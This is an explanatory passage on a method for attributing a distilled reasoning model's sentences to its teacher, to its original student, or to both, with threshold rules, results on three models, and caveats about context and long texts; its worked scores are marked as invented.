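The scores sort the sentences into four classes, using two thresholds, α and β. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.1, based on the judgments of ten annotators, and chose β between 0.1 and 0.2 to separate the classes as clearly as possible. They apply the rules in the order below. The example scores are invented and use a β of 0.15:

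| Class | Rule | Teacher | Original student | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three scores within α of each other | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Teacher | Teacher's score exceeds the student's by more than β | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Student | Student's score exceeds the teacher's by more than β | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Boosted | Teacher and student differ by less than β | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

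A boosted sentence is one that both original models found about equally likely and that distillation usually made more likely.

Liu and colleagues studied three models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions: DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter model with more than one teacher. On average, teacher and boosted sentences made up more than 70% of the sentences. Teacher sentences were most common early in the reasoning, where the model often analysed the question and planned its approach.

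In the two smaller models, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences in wrong ones. In LIMO-v2, correct answers were linked to teacher sentences mainly at the start and to boosted sentences later on. These links don't prove that teacher sentences improve the answers, since easier questions might produce more of them. Liu and colleagues got better evidence from a training experiment. Students trained on the answers with the most teacher sentences scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on average than students trained on randomly chosen answers.

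The method can also help identify an unknown teacher. Liu and colleagues tested a student that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, using first R1 and then gpt-oss-120b as the candidate teacher. With gpt-oss-120b, the wrong candidate, the method attributed fewer sentences to the teacher and more to the student. This was only one comparison between two candidates. It would be difficult to repeat for K3, because an investigator would need token probabilities from Claude and a copy of K3 from before the alleged distillation.

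A "teacher" label can also reflect a weakness of the original student. In DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B's output, sentences labeled "teacher" quickly became dominant after about 4,000 tokens, roughly the longest text the original student could handle. Beyond that length, the student may give even an ordinary sentence a low score because it can no longer process the text well.

All three models also score each sentence after the distilled model's earlier text, so each label holds only in that context. Suppose a distilled model writes "I'm Claude" and then "Anthropic made me". The teacher scores the first sentence 0.60, the original student 0.02 and the distilled model 0.40, so it counts as a teacher sentence. The second sentence scores 0.92, 0.88 and 0.93, because all three models have learned that Anthropic makes Claude. It therefore counts as shared, although the distilled model would probably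 not have written it without the first. Scoring the second sentence again with "I'm Claude" removed would show how much its label depends on the stated name.
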